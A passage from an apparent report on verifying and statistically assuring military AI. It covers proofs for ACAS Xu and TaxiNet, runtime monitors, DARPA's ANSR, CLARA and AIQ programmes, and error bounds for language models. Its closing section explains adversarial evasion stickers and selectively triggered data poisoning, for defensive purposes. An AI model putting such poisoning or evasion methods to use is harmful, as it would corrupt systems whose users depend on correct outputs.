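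This happens often in deep networks. Suppose the first layer has another neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), whose output lies between 0 and 2, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the original neuron's output from this neuron's output. If the tool tracks only the two ranges, it must allow for the lowest value of one combined with the highest value of the other, so it calculates a difference between −1.5 and 2. But both neurons depend on the same quantity, x₁ − 2x₂, and rise and fall together, so the true difference is always between 0 and 0.5. The calculated range is seven times too wide after only two layers, and the calculation for the third layer would start from that inflated range.

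Better tools track how each neuron depends on the original inputs. They still have to approximate ReLU, which bends at zero, by enclosing it between straight lines. For the first neuron above, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 at a point where the real output is 0.

A tool can remove the approximation by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's sum is negative and one where it is positive. Each case is then exact, but every neuron that could fall on either side of zero may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Practical tools combine the two methods and split only where the approximation is too loose to settle the question.

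As of 2026, the largest networks with published proofs of this kind seem to have around 140 million weights. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, proved properties of two such image classifiers, VGG16 and VGG19. Each proof covered only a narrow range of disturbances to one picture. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to progress, since a proof about a huge network and a tiny set of inputs may be easier than one about a small network and a wide set. The largest open language models have about a trillion weights. (DARPA's AIQ programme looks for a different kind of guarantee about generative models.)

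Researchers can certify somewhat larger networks if they accept a statistical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. A theorem converts the size of the majority into a limit, and no change to the original image smaller than that limit can alter the answer. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used this method with two networks totalling over 800 million weights. They certified correct answers for 71% of test images against any change no larger in total than altering one colour value in one pixel by half its range. Because the program estimates the majority by sampling, any given certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

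Proofs can also fail because of rounding. Most tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that is running. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared the network safe for them.

### ACAS Xu and collision avoidance

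The standard test case for these tools is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated a table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. The table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, too much for typical certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it using less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no action needed) and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. These networks are well suited to formal verification because every input has a physical meaning and engineers can write down at least some of what the advice should be.

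Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties. Four of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
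| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the new advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 35 failures concern aircraft that are far apart, so they would be more likely to cause a needless turn than a collision. They are still useful because the tool produced a specific input for each one, which engineers could examine and a random test might never have hit. The proofs took many hours of computing in 2017, but later tools cut most of them to seconds.

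Whether two aircraft collide depends on how they move over the next minute and what further advice they receive, so a proof about one piece of advice does not establish that they will miss each other. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a model of how aircraft can turn, climb and accelerate. They proved that some simplified systems modelled on the ACAS X family would prevent every collision, as long as the aircraft stayed within the assumed limits. When they relaxed those limits, dangerous encounters became possible, which matters for defence use because an enemy aircraft has no reason to stay within them.

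### TaxiNet and runway steering

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, uses pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. An ordinary controller then uses those estimates to steer the aircraft. Researchers in Assured Autonomy used TaxiNet as a test case closer to the difficult problems of military perception.

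The taxiing network's inputs are pixels, so nobody could write rules for them as they could for ACAS Xu. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) instead specified that the whole aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. They ran the system in a flight simulator while a program searched for failures by varying the starting position, cloud, rain and time of day. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line, and some in which it left the runway. They used the results to retrain the network, which removed several kinds of failure and improved the steering overall. Even a search that finds no more failures doesn't prove the system safe, because it tests only some of the possible conditions.

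In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that would make the aircraft fail. They found sequences that checking each image separately could not have revealed, because slight steering errors in the same direction can add up from one image to the next.

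Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) obtained a proof in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a second network to generate pictures of the runway from the aircraft's position, its heading and a couple of numbers that represent other variation. The combined network takes only a handful of inputs, few enough for a verification tool to handle. The researchers proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

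The researchers acknowledged an obvious weakness, which is that the generator may never draw some features of a real runway scene, such as a puddle, a skid mark or a low sun. They proposed a measure of how much of the real variety the generator captures, but it has to be estimated from a sample of real pictures. So although the proof is sound, its relevance to an actual runway is a statistical question.

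### Runtime monitors

Engineers can also leave the learned component unproved and restrict what it can do. The usual design has a learned controller, a simpler trusted backup, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. For the Army ground vehicle discussed earlier, the learned controller could drive, the backup could apply the brakes, and the monitor could compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance needed to stop.

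A vehicle moving at speed v has a stopping distance of vt + v²/2a, where t is the system's reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 3 + 10 = 13 metres. The monitor must switch before the gap falls below 13 metres plus an allowance for the time until its next check and for measurement error.

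The safety argument is by induction. The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup can stop it safely. At each step, the monitor lets the learned controller act only if the vehicle will still be in such a state afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition it can stop the vehicle in time. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds for a network of any size, and even for a controller that acts at random.

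The safety proof therefore depends on the monitor, the backup and the model of the vehicle. This is an advantage when all three are simple, because engineers can write requirements for a braking system, trace them to the code and certify it by traditional methods. But the model of the vehicle has to be right. On mud that halves the braking, the same vehicle needs 23 metres to stop, and a monitor set for a dry road would switch to the backup ten metres too late.

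The argument fails if no safe backup exists. Braking works for a supply vehicle on an empty road, but a vehicle that stops in an ambush may get its passengers killed. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, and climbing to a safe height does not help if an enemy missile battery covers that height. A safety pilot can be the backup in a test aircraft, but not in an uncrewed combat aircraft. For an armed vehicle, holding fire is simple and always available, and it is a good backup when the danger is killing a civilian. But if the gun is defending soldiers against an incoming drone, holding fire may get them killed.

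A monitor also fails if it depends on the same faulty sensor or network as the controller. Suppose it gets its list of obstacles from the neural network that processes the camera images. If the network misses a person, the list is empty, so the monitor calculates a large gap and does nothing. With a separate radar or laser scanner, the monitor could still prevent many collisions, because these sensors can detect a solid object without recognising it. But they cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and there may be no simple measurement that can.

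Some researchers have responded by building monitors that detect when an input is unfamiliar. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes monitors that Vanderbilt University researchers built and evaluated on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. The monitors use a statistical method called conformal prediction. Engineers set aside normal examples and score how strange each one is. When a new input arrives, the monitor counts how many of the normal examples were at least as strange. If 4 of 999 were, the standard formula gives (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%, and a monitor with a 1% threshold would raise an alarm.

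The method guarantees that false alarms on normal images will average no more than 1%, provided that the new images come from the same source as the stored ones. It does not guarantee that the monitor will detect an abnormal image. The network can also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. These monitors often contain learned components of their own, so certifiers would have to ask, on a smaller scale, whether those components can be proved safe.

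In its 2022 call for proposals, DARPA accepted that monitoring and recovery keep a system safe in operation, but pointed out that a brittle network triggers the backup so often that the system may fail in its mission. For example, a vehicle that brakes for every shadow is safe but impractical. The only available repair was to retrain the network, which might not remove the defect.

### ANSR

These complaints led to Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, or ANSR, which DARPA announced in June 2022. Symbolic AI is an older kind of AI in which programmers write explicit rules and facts. Engineers can inspect and analyse these rules, but they work poorly with raw camera data and in situations the programmers did not foresee. ANSR's hypothesis is that a system combining symbolic rules with machine learning will handle new situations better and also provide evidence for its own assurance.

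In the intended demonstration, a drone would map activity in a busy city by itself while carrying an "effects payload", which usually means a weapon. A person would supervise the payload's use. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names eight organisations that would develop the algorithms, four of which would also work on assurance methods. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate the results. The programme would have three phases, starting in simulation and ending with a live exercise at a military site. Budget figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) add up to about $47 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2026.

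*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the test platform, which Systems & Technology Research built with Microsoft on top of a drone simulator. The platform generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighbourhood for the first evaluation, varying the snow, fog, wind and camera noise. Besides camera images, the platform gives the drone written facts and rules, such as a zone it must not enter, the probability that a car is in a certain area, or that the target car has a garage to its right.

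In *NEUSIS* (2024), Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues at Monash University in Australia gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in an area 500 metres square. Neural networks found and described the cars in the images. A separate model of the surroundings combined sightings over time and rejected impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground. Conventional planning software chose the drone's route.

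The Monash system located 61.8% of the target cars to within 5 metres, compared with 29.6% for a baseline built from existing software. The baseline's figure overstates its accuracy, because it made many false reports and needed only one correct report to score a success. Without its model of the surroundings, the Monash system found only 40.3%, which is fairly good evidence that explicit knowledge helped.

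This performance is far below what a certifier would accept for a weapon. About 40% of the cars in the system's end-of-mission reports were wrong. The drone also began with an accurate map of buildings and trees, and Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Most importantly, the experiment measured how well the system performed but did not prove anything about the system. The rule that removes cars from inside walls is easy to inspect, but the networks that detect the cars are as hard to verify as before.

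Keno and colleagues planned to run tests on a real drone and to connect to tak.gov, the website for a mapping system that military units and civilian agencies widely use. That connection would be the most direct route to military users. No results from the live exercise seem to be public, nor does any record of a military service adopting the work.

### CLARA

On 10 February 2026, DARPA published the call for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), its newest programme in this line of research. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the common practice of attaching a rule-based checker to the outside of a language model or other learned system. CLARA's teams must instead use logical reasoning inside the learned model, both when it is trained and when it gives answers. A DARPA amendment (2026) moved the expected start to 22 June. Each team can receive up to $2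 million over two years, so this is early research, not weapons development.

Programme manager Grosof (2026) defines assurance in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as "verifiability with strong explainability". A system must automatically prove each answer in steps that a subject expert can follow. In the 15-month first phase, a team must combine at least one learned technique with one logical technique and make no more errors than the best existing system on its chosen task. In the next nine months, it must combine at least three techniques and need less training data than existing systems.

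Grosof cites the DeepProbLog system as an example of how learning and logic can fit together. In its best-known exercise, neural networks classify images of two handwritten digits, and a logical rule adds the digits. The training data give only the total for each pair. If the images show 3 and 5 and the system outputs 9, the error passes back through the rule and adjusts the networks, which gradually learn to recognise individual digits without labels for them.

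The exercise also shows that such a proof depends on the accuracy of the network's probabilities. If the network gives a 90% probability each to the first digit being 3 and the second being 5, the rule proves that the total is 8 with a probability of at least 81%, assuming the errors are independent. But if the network is wrong half the time when it reports 90%, the proved figure is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

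A potential bidder raised this problem, and also asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before an attack could include a school bus. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) replied that CLARA's systems should indicate how reliable their probabilities are, for example by giving upper and lower limits. This is a sensible technical answer, since a commander should treat "between 20% and 95%" differently from "about 60%". It doesn't explain how engineers would establish the limits for a network in an unfamiliar place, or which probability would justify an attack, though the second question is one for commanders and lawyers anyway.

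Another difficulty is computing time. A full table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables with about 61,000 entries in total are enough. Grosof hopes to exploit this kind of structure. Statements about a real battlefield may not form independent groups, because the same fog or jammer can affect many of them at once. DARPA expects learning the structure from data to be one of the programme's technical challenges.

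Grosof's example of a built-in safeguard is a rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. CLARA could plausibly produce a system that provably obeys this rule whenever it has identified the bus. The first phase will last until about September 2027 if it began on time, so there is little evidence yet of whether the teams can build such a system.

### The missing specification

All of this work faces the same objection, that a proof needs a specification and nobody can write one for "recognise a vehicle correctly", just as nobody could write low-level requirements for a network that finds runways. DARPA seems partly aware of this, since it informally defines trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform an "underspecified task".

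One option is to take a picture that a person has labelled as a truck and prove only that no small change to the pixels will alter the network's answer. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, changing each value by at most one brightness level allows 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variations, far more than anyone could test, though they all look the same to a person. The proof is useful against an opponent who tampers slightly with an image, but engineers learn almost nothing from it about how the network will handle a truck seen from behind, under a net or half covered in snow.

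Another approach is to specify how the whole system must behave and measure the perception component's errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) did this for an aircraft taxiing system in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. They replaced the camera and its network with a table of how often the network had made each kind of error on a representative set of images, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would violate a safety requirement. This may be the most promising route to certification, because a requirement such as "do not leave the runway" is easy to write down and the calculation shows which errors matter.

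The result is reliable only if the table is. Suppose a proof shows that the Army's vehicle can hit a pedestrian only if its camera misses the person in five consecutive pictures. If the camera misses 1% of people and each miss is independent, the chance is one in ten billion. If the misses happen because the person is wearing camouflage, the camera will probably miss all five times, and the chance is close to 1%. A proof about the network's weights cannot show which figure is right, so testers have to find out by putting people in camouflage in front of the vehicle.

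Engineers can also specify part of the task. Nobody can define a truck completely, but engineers can state as rules that a truck does not float, pass through a wall or move 200 metres between two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart. A system can reject any detection that breaks these rules, as the Monash drone did, and engineers can prove that it always does so. The rules do not catch more plausible mistakes, such as labelling a school bus as a troop carrier, because the two are about the same size and drive on the same roads.

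## Can the performance of a generative model be guaranteed?

A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. The largest are far too big for the formal proofs that work on collision avoidance networks, and nobody can list every prompt a user might type. Any guarantee therefore has to be statistical, setting an upper limit on how often the model will be wrong. Statistical methods have provided such guarantees for decades, but only for the kinds of prompts that testers sampled. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme is trying to find out whether mathematics can extend them to kinds that nobody has tested.

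### The AIQ programme

DARPA announced AIQ in May 2024 and published the call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), that June. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modelling, will make it possible to guarantee what an AI system can do. DARPA also wants to know when and why an ability appears.

DARPA described existing tests as ad hoc and lacking a rigorous theory. Its main example was the belief that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, which later research traced to poor scoring. If a ten-word answer earns a mark only when every word is right, and errors are independent, a steady rise in a model's accuracy on each word from 70% to 80% to 90% lifts its score from 3% to 11% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap. DARPA was also worried about evidence that simple prompts can extract thousands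 of characters of training data, and that the problem gets worse in larger models.

AIQ divides capabilities into three levels. To see how they differ, suppose the Army gave its mechanics a language model that answers questions about repairing the ground vehicle discussed earlier.

For specific problems, researchers try to predict how the model will do on one question from its results on others. They can check a theory by holding back the results on some test questions and predicting them from the rest. One tool DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Suppose software places similar questions close together, and researchers can prove that the model's chance of a correct answer changes by at most 2 percentage points per unit of distance. If the model answers one question correctly 95% of the time, it must answer any question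 three units away correctly at least 89% of the time. However, the limits that researchers can prove for large networks tend to be very loose. If the limit were 50 points per unit, the model's chance of answering a question three units away correctly could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The next level is classes of problems, such as diagnosing electrical faults, and how those classes combine. Diagnosing a fault might require the model to read a wiring diagram and convert units. If it does each correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it does both correctly about 90% of the time. A useful theory would have to predict when the errors are not independent.

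For natural classes of problems, researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a kind of task and asking which model design suits it, ideally before anyone trains the model. DARPA asks, for example, whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning.

For specific problems, DARPA set a target that predictions be within 5% of the value later measured. Meeting it would be a real theoretical advance, but it is a loose standard for safety. A prediction of 97% accuracy would pass even if the measured accuracy were 93%, which would mean more than twice as many errors as predicted.

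The work has two technical areas. In the first, mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists derive theories, and in the second, evaluation specialists test those theories on full-scale models. DARPA did not let any organisation work in both, so no team tests its own theories. Evaluators use open models, and the plan was to train them further before the tests, presumably so that theorists could not fit their predictions to a model they already knew.

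Each of the programme's two phases lasts 18 months and ends with an evaluation. The first phase covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and model architectures. DARPA told bidders to budget from 15 January 2025, so the first phase would end in July 2026 and the programme in January 2028. At least one contract came later, a $1,768,725 award to the research institute SRI International on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). No results from the first phase's evaluation seem to be public.

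Kitware, a software company, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had won a $3.7 million contract to lead testing and evaluation. Researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University have a $1.8 million DARPA award with very similar aims, although the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* does not name the programme. The researchers want a model to give stable answers when users phrase a prompt slightly differently, and are also studying how models perform on unfamiliar tasks and under deliberate manipulation.

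On its programme page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA promises to work closely with NIST and the Pentagon so that people can predict how a system will perform when the stakes are high. DARPA has said little publicly about what NIST contributes. The call assigns a government team to help design the tests but doesn't name the team's members.

### Reworded questions

When DARPA launched the programme, its manager, Patrick Shafto, complained that evaluators give AI systems quizzes "like we would give to a person". In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), he argued that there is no reason to expect a system to give the same answers after even a simple rewording of the questions, let alone in real applications.

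A quiz works fairly well for people because a mechanic who can explain how to bleed a brake line can usually do so however someone asks. Suppose a language model gets 900 out of 1,000 benchmark questions right, with each question asked in one wording. It might get those 900 questions right in any wording. Or it might have memorised the benchmark from its training data and get only 600 right when mechanics ask in their own words. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases, because it measures performance only on the 1,000 wordings tested.

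Testers can sample several wordings of each question, but then they have to decide what counts as success. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in every wording and the other 20% correctly in half of their wordings, its average accuracy is 90%. Its accuracy is only 80% if a question counts as passed when every wording gets a correct answer. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference based on a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. In experiments, they found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions, and they want evaluators to write those assumptions down.

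### A bound, a confidence level and a population

A complete guarantee about the repair assistant might be that, with 95% confidence, it answers incorrectly at most 4% of the questions that mechanics at a certain group of bases ask during routine maintenance. This includes an error bound, a confidence level and the population of questions the bound covers. If any of these is missing, a commander cannot tell what the guarantee means.

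To obtain such a guarantee, testers draw n questions at random from the population, get one fresh answer to each and mark it right or wrong. Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the share of wrong answers in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, testers set the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality, 2exp(−2nε²), to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). To estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point (ε = 0.01), they need 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400, independent test cases.

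| Margin of error at 95% confidence | Independent test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 185 |
| 5 percentage points | 738 |
| 1 percentage point | About 18,400 |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 1.84 million |

The calculation works for a model of any size, and testers don't need to know the model's internal structure. It also allows for the randomness of generative models, as long as each answer is newly generated with the settings users will have. Because it assumes nothing about the error rate, it requires more cases than necessary when errors are rare. By comparison, the 3/n rule needs only 300 trials to show that the rate is at most 1%, if none of them fails.

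Independence is harder to achieve. A team could produce 18,400 cases by writing 920 questions in 20 wordings each. But if the model gives the wrong torque for a bolt in one wording, it will probably do so in the other 19. In the worst case, the test gives only as much information as 920 independent cases, and the margin grows from 1 point to about 4.5.

If the person or program marking the answers is wrong 2% of the time, the measured error rate can be off by up to 2 percentage points, no matter how many questions the testers add.

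*BEAVER* (2025) gives a real example with all three parts. The tool calculates firm limits on how a model can respond to a single prompt, and the researchers used it to classify 300 randomly drawn prompts per task as risky or not. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their privacy collection were risky for every one of the five models tested. An official could act on this guarantee, even though it is a guarantee of bad performance.

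Small samples can give bounds too wide to be very useful. *Lumos* (2025) used 50 prompts to bound, with 95% confidence, the probability that a model would generate private data. For a Llama model, the lower and upper bounds averaged 0.39 and 0.90 over ten specifications.

Testing may also fail to reveal rare harms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful answers, the standard interval has a lower limit of zero. Testers then cannot tell a model that never gives a harmful answer from one that does so once in every 100,000 answers. If the second model answered a million questions a day, it would give about ten harmful answers daily.

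Guarantees that hold for every small change to a prompt take much more computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples to compute a certificate for each of 50 harmful prompts. The full set took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence individually, but the researchers did not claim 99% for all 50 together. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 50 were correct could be as low as about 61%.

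### How the guarantee lapses

Suppose 90% of the questions in the Army's test are routine and 10% concern unusual damage. The assistant gets 1% of the routine questions wrong and 21% of the others, so its overall error rate is 3%. With 18,400 cases, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 4%. The brigade then deploys to a war, where half the questions concern unusual damage. The error rate rises to 11%, although the model has not changed and the testers made no mistake. Their guarantee applied only to the mix of questions represented in the test.

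If testers measure the error rate for each kind of question separately, they can calculate the overall rate for any mix of them. But this doesn't help with a kind of question they never tested, such as one about an improvised part taken from a captured truck.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a similar effect. Each model stated its confidence in its answer, and a confidence threshold determined whether to accept the answer or pass the question to a person. The researchers certified a threshold only if a statistical bound on the error rate of accepted answers was below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, only three combinations of model and question set passed. One was Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, where the model answered 93.3% of the questions itself and got 10.8% of those wrong.

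With a limit of 10%, no model passed. Even for Qwen2.5-14B, which got only 8.1% wrong on ARC under the looser limit, there was too little data to prove that its true error rate was below 10%.

The researchers then applied thresholds set on ARC to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B had an error rate of 30.8%, well over the 20% limit. Gemma3-4B accepted only 14.4% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. Its result shows how badly a threshold can transfer to another dataset, but it doesn't show a valid guarantee failing, because Gemma3-4B had never received a certificate on ARC.

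In theory, testers could allow for a shift by measuring its size. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of two populations that fall into any one category. If it is at most 40 percentage points, as in the Army example, the error rate can rise by at most 40 points. The guarantee then becomes "at most 44% wrong", which is correct but too weak to be useful. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that nobody can estimate this distance reliably from samples when the range of possible data is huge, as it is for text.

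AIQ would be most valuable here, if it succeeds. The Army cannot learn the error rate on unusual damage from routine testing alone, however extensive, but a successful theory would let it predict that rate from the results on routine questions.

### Results by late 2026

The most tangible product is Kitware's Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit, or MAGNET. Researchers enter a theoretical claim and its assumptions on an evaluation card, and the software runs experiments to check whether the claim holds. For example, a researcher might claim that a model's accuracy on reworded questions will stay within 5 points of its accuracy on the originals. Kitware also plans to generate especially hard questions from outside the usual subject areas, where a theory is most likely to fail.

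The 2025 workshop paper *MAGNET* described the toolkit as a prototype and presented a vision for it rather than theories it had confirmed. By August 2026, in *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026*, Kitware called it an open-source system for evaluating guarantees on the capabilities of frontier models, but gave no scores.

Kitware also reported that Shafto had presented work in which AI translates AIQ's theories into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A Lean proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a real model satisfies those assumptions. If a sound experiment contradicts a checked theorem's prediction about a model, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for that model. MAGNET could be quite good at finding such cases.

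Among the theoretical papers, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), which AIQ helped to fund, bears most directly on distribution shift. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that infers a straight-line relationship from pairs of numbers. For very large problems, they derived an exact formula for the error when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The formula yields a measure of how well the two sets of tasks match, which also predicted the performance of more realistic transformers in their experiments. Training on a wider variety of tasks could improve or worsen performance, depending on the match. This is the sort of result AIQ was meant to produce, but inferring a line from clean numbers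 is a much simpler task than advising a mechanic.

Other researchers assume that they can see only a model's answers, which is realistic for most commercial models. AIQ funded *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), which concerns how to classify models in this situation. A related paper, *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025), explains one way to compare them. Researchers ask several models the same questions repeatedly, convert the answers into numbers and use these to represent each model as a point, so that models with similar answers lie close together. More answers improve the estimates of the points' positions but cost money, so the paper derives bounds on the error for a limited number of answers, assuming that repeated answers to a question are independent. Comparing these positions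 could help an evaluator notice that a supplier had changed a model without saying so, but the evaluator would still need to test whether the new model performed well.

AIQ also supported one author of *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. DARPA's call listed them among the promising approaches.

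None of this published work guarantees the performance of a deployed military system, and researchers connected with AIQ do not claim that it does. Several helped to organise a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, which attracted more than 100 papers. The organisers' announcement, ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, acknowledged that current benchmarks do not guarantee what a model can do, and that theoretical advances rarely influence benchmark design. DARPA had made much the same complaint two years earlier.

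### Open-ended tasks

When DARPA launched AIQ, it pointed out that engineers use mathematics to build reliable bridges, jets and rockets, but have no comparable methods for generative AI. Shafto suggested that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, may make it possible to guarantee what AI can do. The comparison with bridges is encouraging, but it makes the problem look somewhat easier than it is. A bridge engineer knows roughly what loads to expect and can agree with other engineers on what counts as a collapse. If an officer asks a language model to summarise the threats in a valley, two experienced colleagues may disagree about whether the summary is right, in which case there is no single error rate to estimate using Hoeffding's inequality.

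Testers can partly get round this by checking definite properties, such as whether the summary mentions every enemy unit in the source reports and whether it contains any invented coordinates. Estimating 100 such failure rates from one set of summaries, each to within 1 percentage point and with 95% confidence in all of them together, takes about 41,500 cases. That is a little over twice as many as a single rate needs, because the required number of cases grows with the logarithm of the number of checks.

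Aiyer and colleagues show how far this approach extends for yes-or-no tests that compare a model's output with a reference source. Even for an infinite family of tests, a finite sample is enough to estimate the largest discrepancy, provided the family is not too complex in a precise mathematical sense. If it is too complex, testers can still compare two models, but the one they choose may be about three times as far from the reference as the other, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

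Some popular measures fail altogether because rare events dominate them. One is average "surprise", which measures how improbable real documents are under the model and has no upper limit. Suppose the surprise is 1 for nearly every document but 10 million for one in a million. The true average is about 11, but 99% of the time a sample of 10,000 documents will include none of the rare ones and give an average of 1.

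The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) further supports the sceptics. It covers conventional algorithms that use advice from a learned model and have mathematical limits on how badly they can perform when that advice is poor. A language model can supply the advice if its text is converted into a well-defined object that satisfies the conditions of the relevant theorem. The survey found no work proving that a particular language model always meets such conditions, and no result that extends a general guarantee to free-form output. Reliable confidence estimates are not enough on their own to provide such a guarantee.

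This argument covers only existing theorems and doesn't rule out better ones. But it suggests that the Army would do better to narrow the task than to wait for a guarantee about free-form advice. The repair assistant could return only a part number, which software would check against the vehicle's parts catalogue. Testers could then measure how often it chose the wrong part. The mechanic would lose the explanation of how to fit the part, which may have been the main reason for using a language model.

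## How well do military AI systems withstand deliberate attack?

Ordinary testing estimates how often a system fails on inputs that arrive by chance, but an enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose the Army's ground vehicle misreads one camera image in a million. Testers who draw 100,000 images at random have about a 90% chance of seeing no error, and by the 3/n rule they could then claim a failure rate of at most 0.003%. That figure would still be right for a road nobody had tampered with, but an opponent who finds one of the rare bad images, and can recreate it with paint or a printed sheet, may be able to make every passing vehicle fail.

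Tests with random noise can mislead in the same way. A very simple classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 colour values in a picture by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. If noise moves every value up or down at random by one brightness level, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.4. An opponent who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that none cancel, which shifts the total by about 150. A person would not notice either change. Real networks are far more complicated, but this effect helps explain why a network that copes with ordinary camera noise can fail on a tiny deliberate change.

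According to DARPA's *SABER*, much of the work on robustness has dealt with natural changes in a system's surroundings. But researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output.

### Evasion, poisoning and theft

An evasion attack changes the input a system receives in use so that it gives a wrong answer. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes a network misclassify a tank as a school bus. An attacker can do this by putting something in the camera's view, without breaking into any computer.

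In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data. This is particularly hard to test for because the damage can be selective. In one of DARPA's examples, a poisoned model performs well on test ranges but badly in a particular environment. The independent test set that the Pentagon's manual requires would probably reveal general damage, but it would not reveal a fault that appears only with an object or pattern the testers don't know about. Programmes that retrain their models on images from the field also give the enemy a chance to stage what the cameras record.

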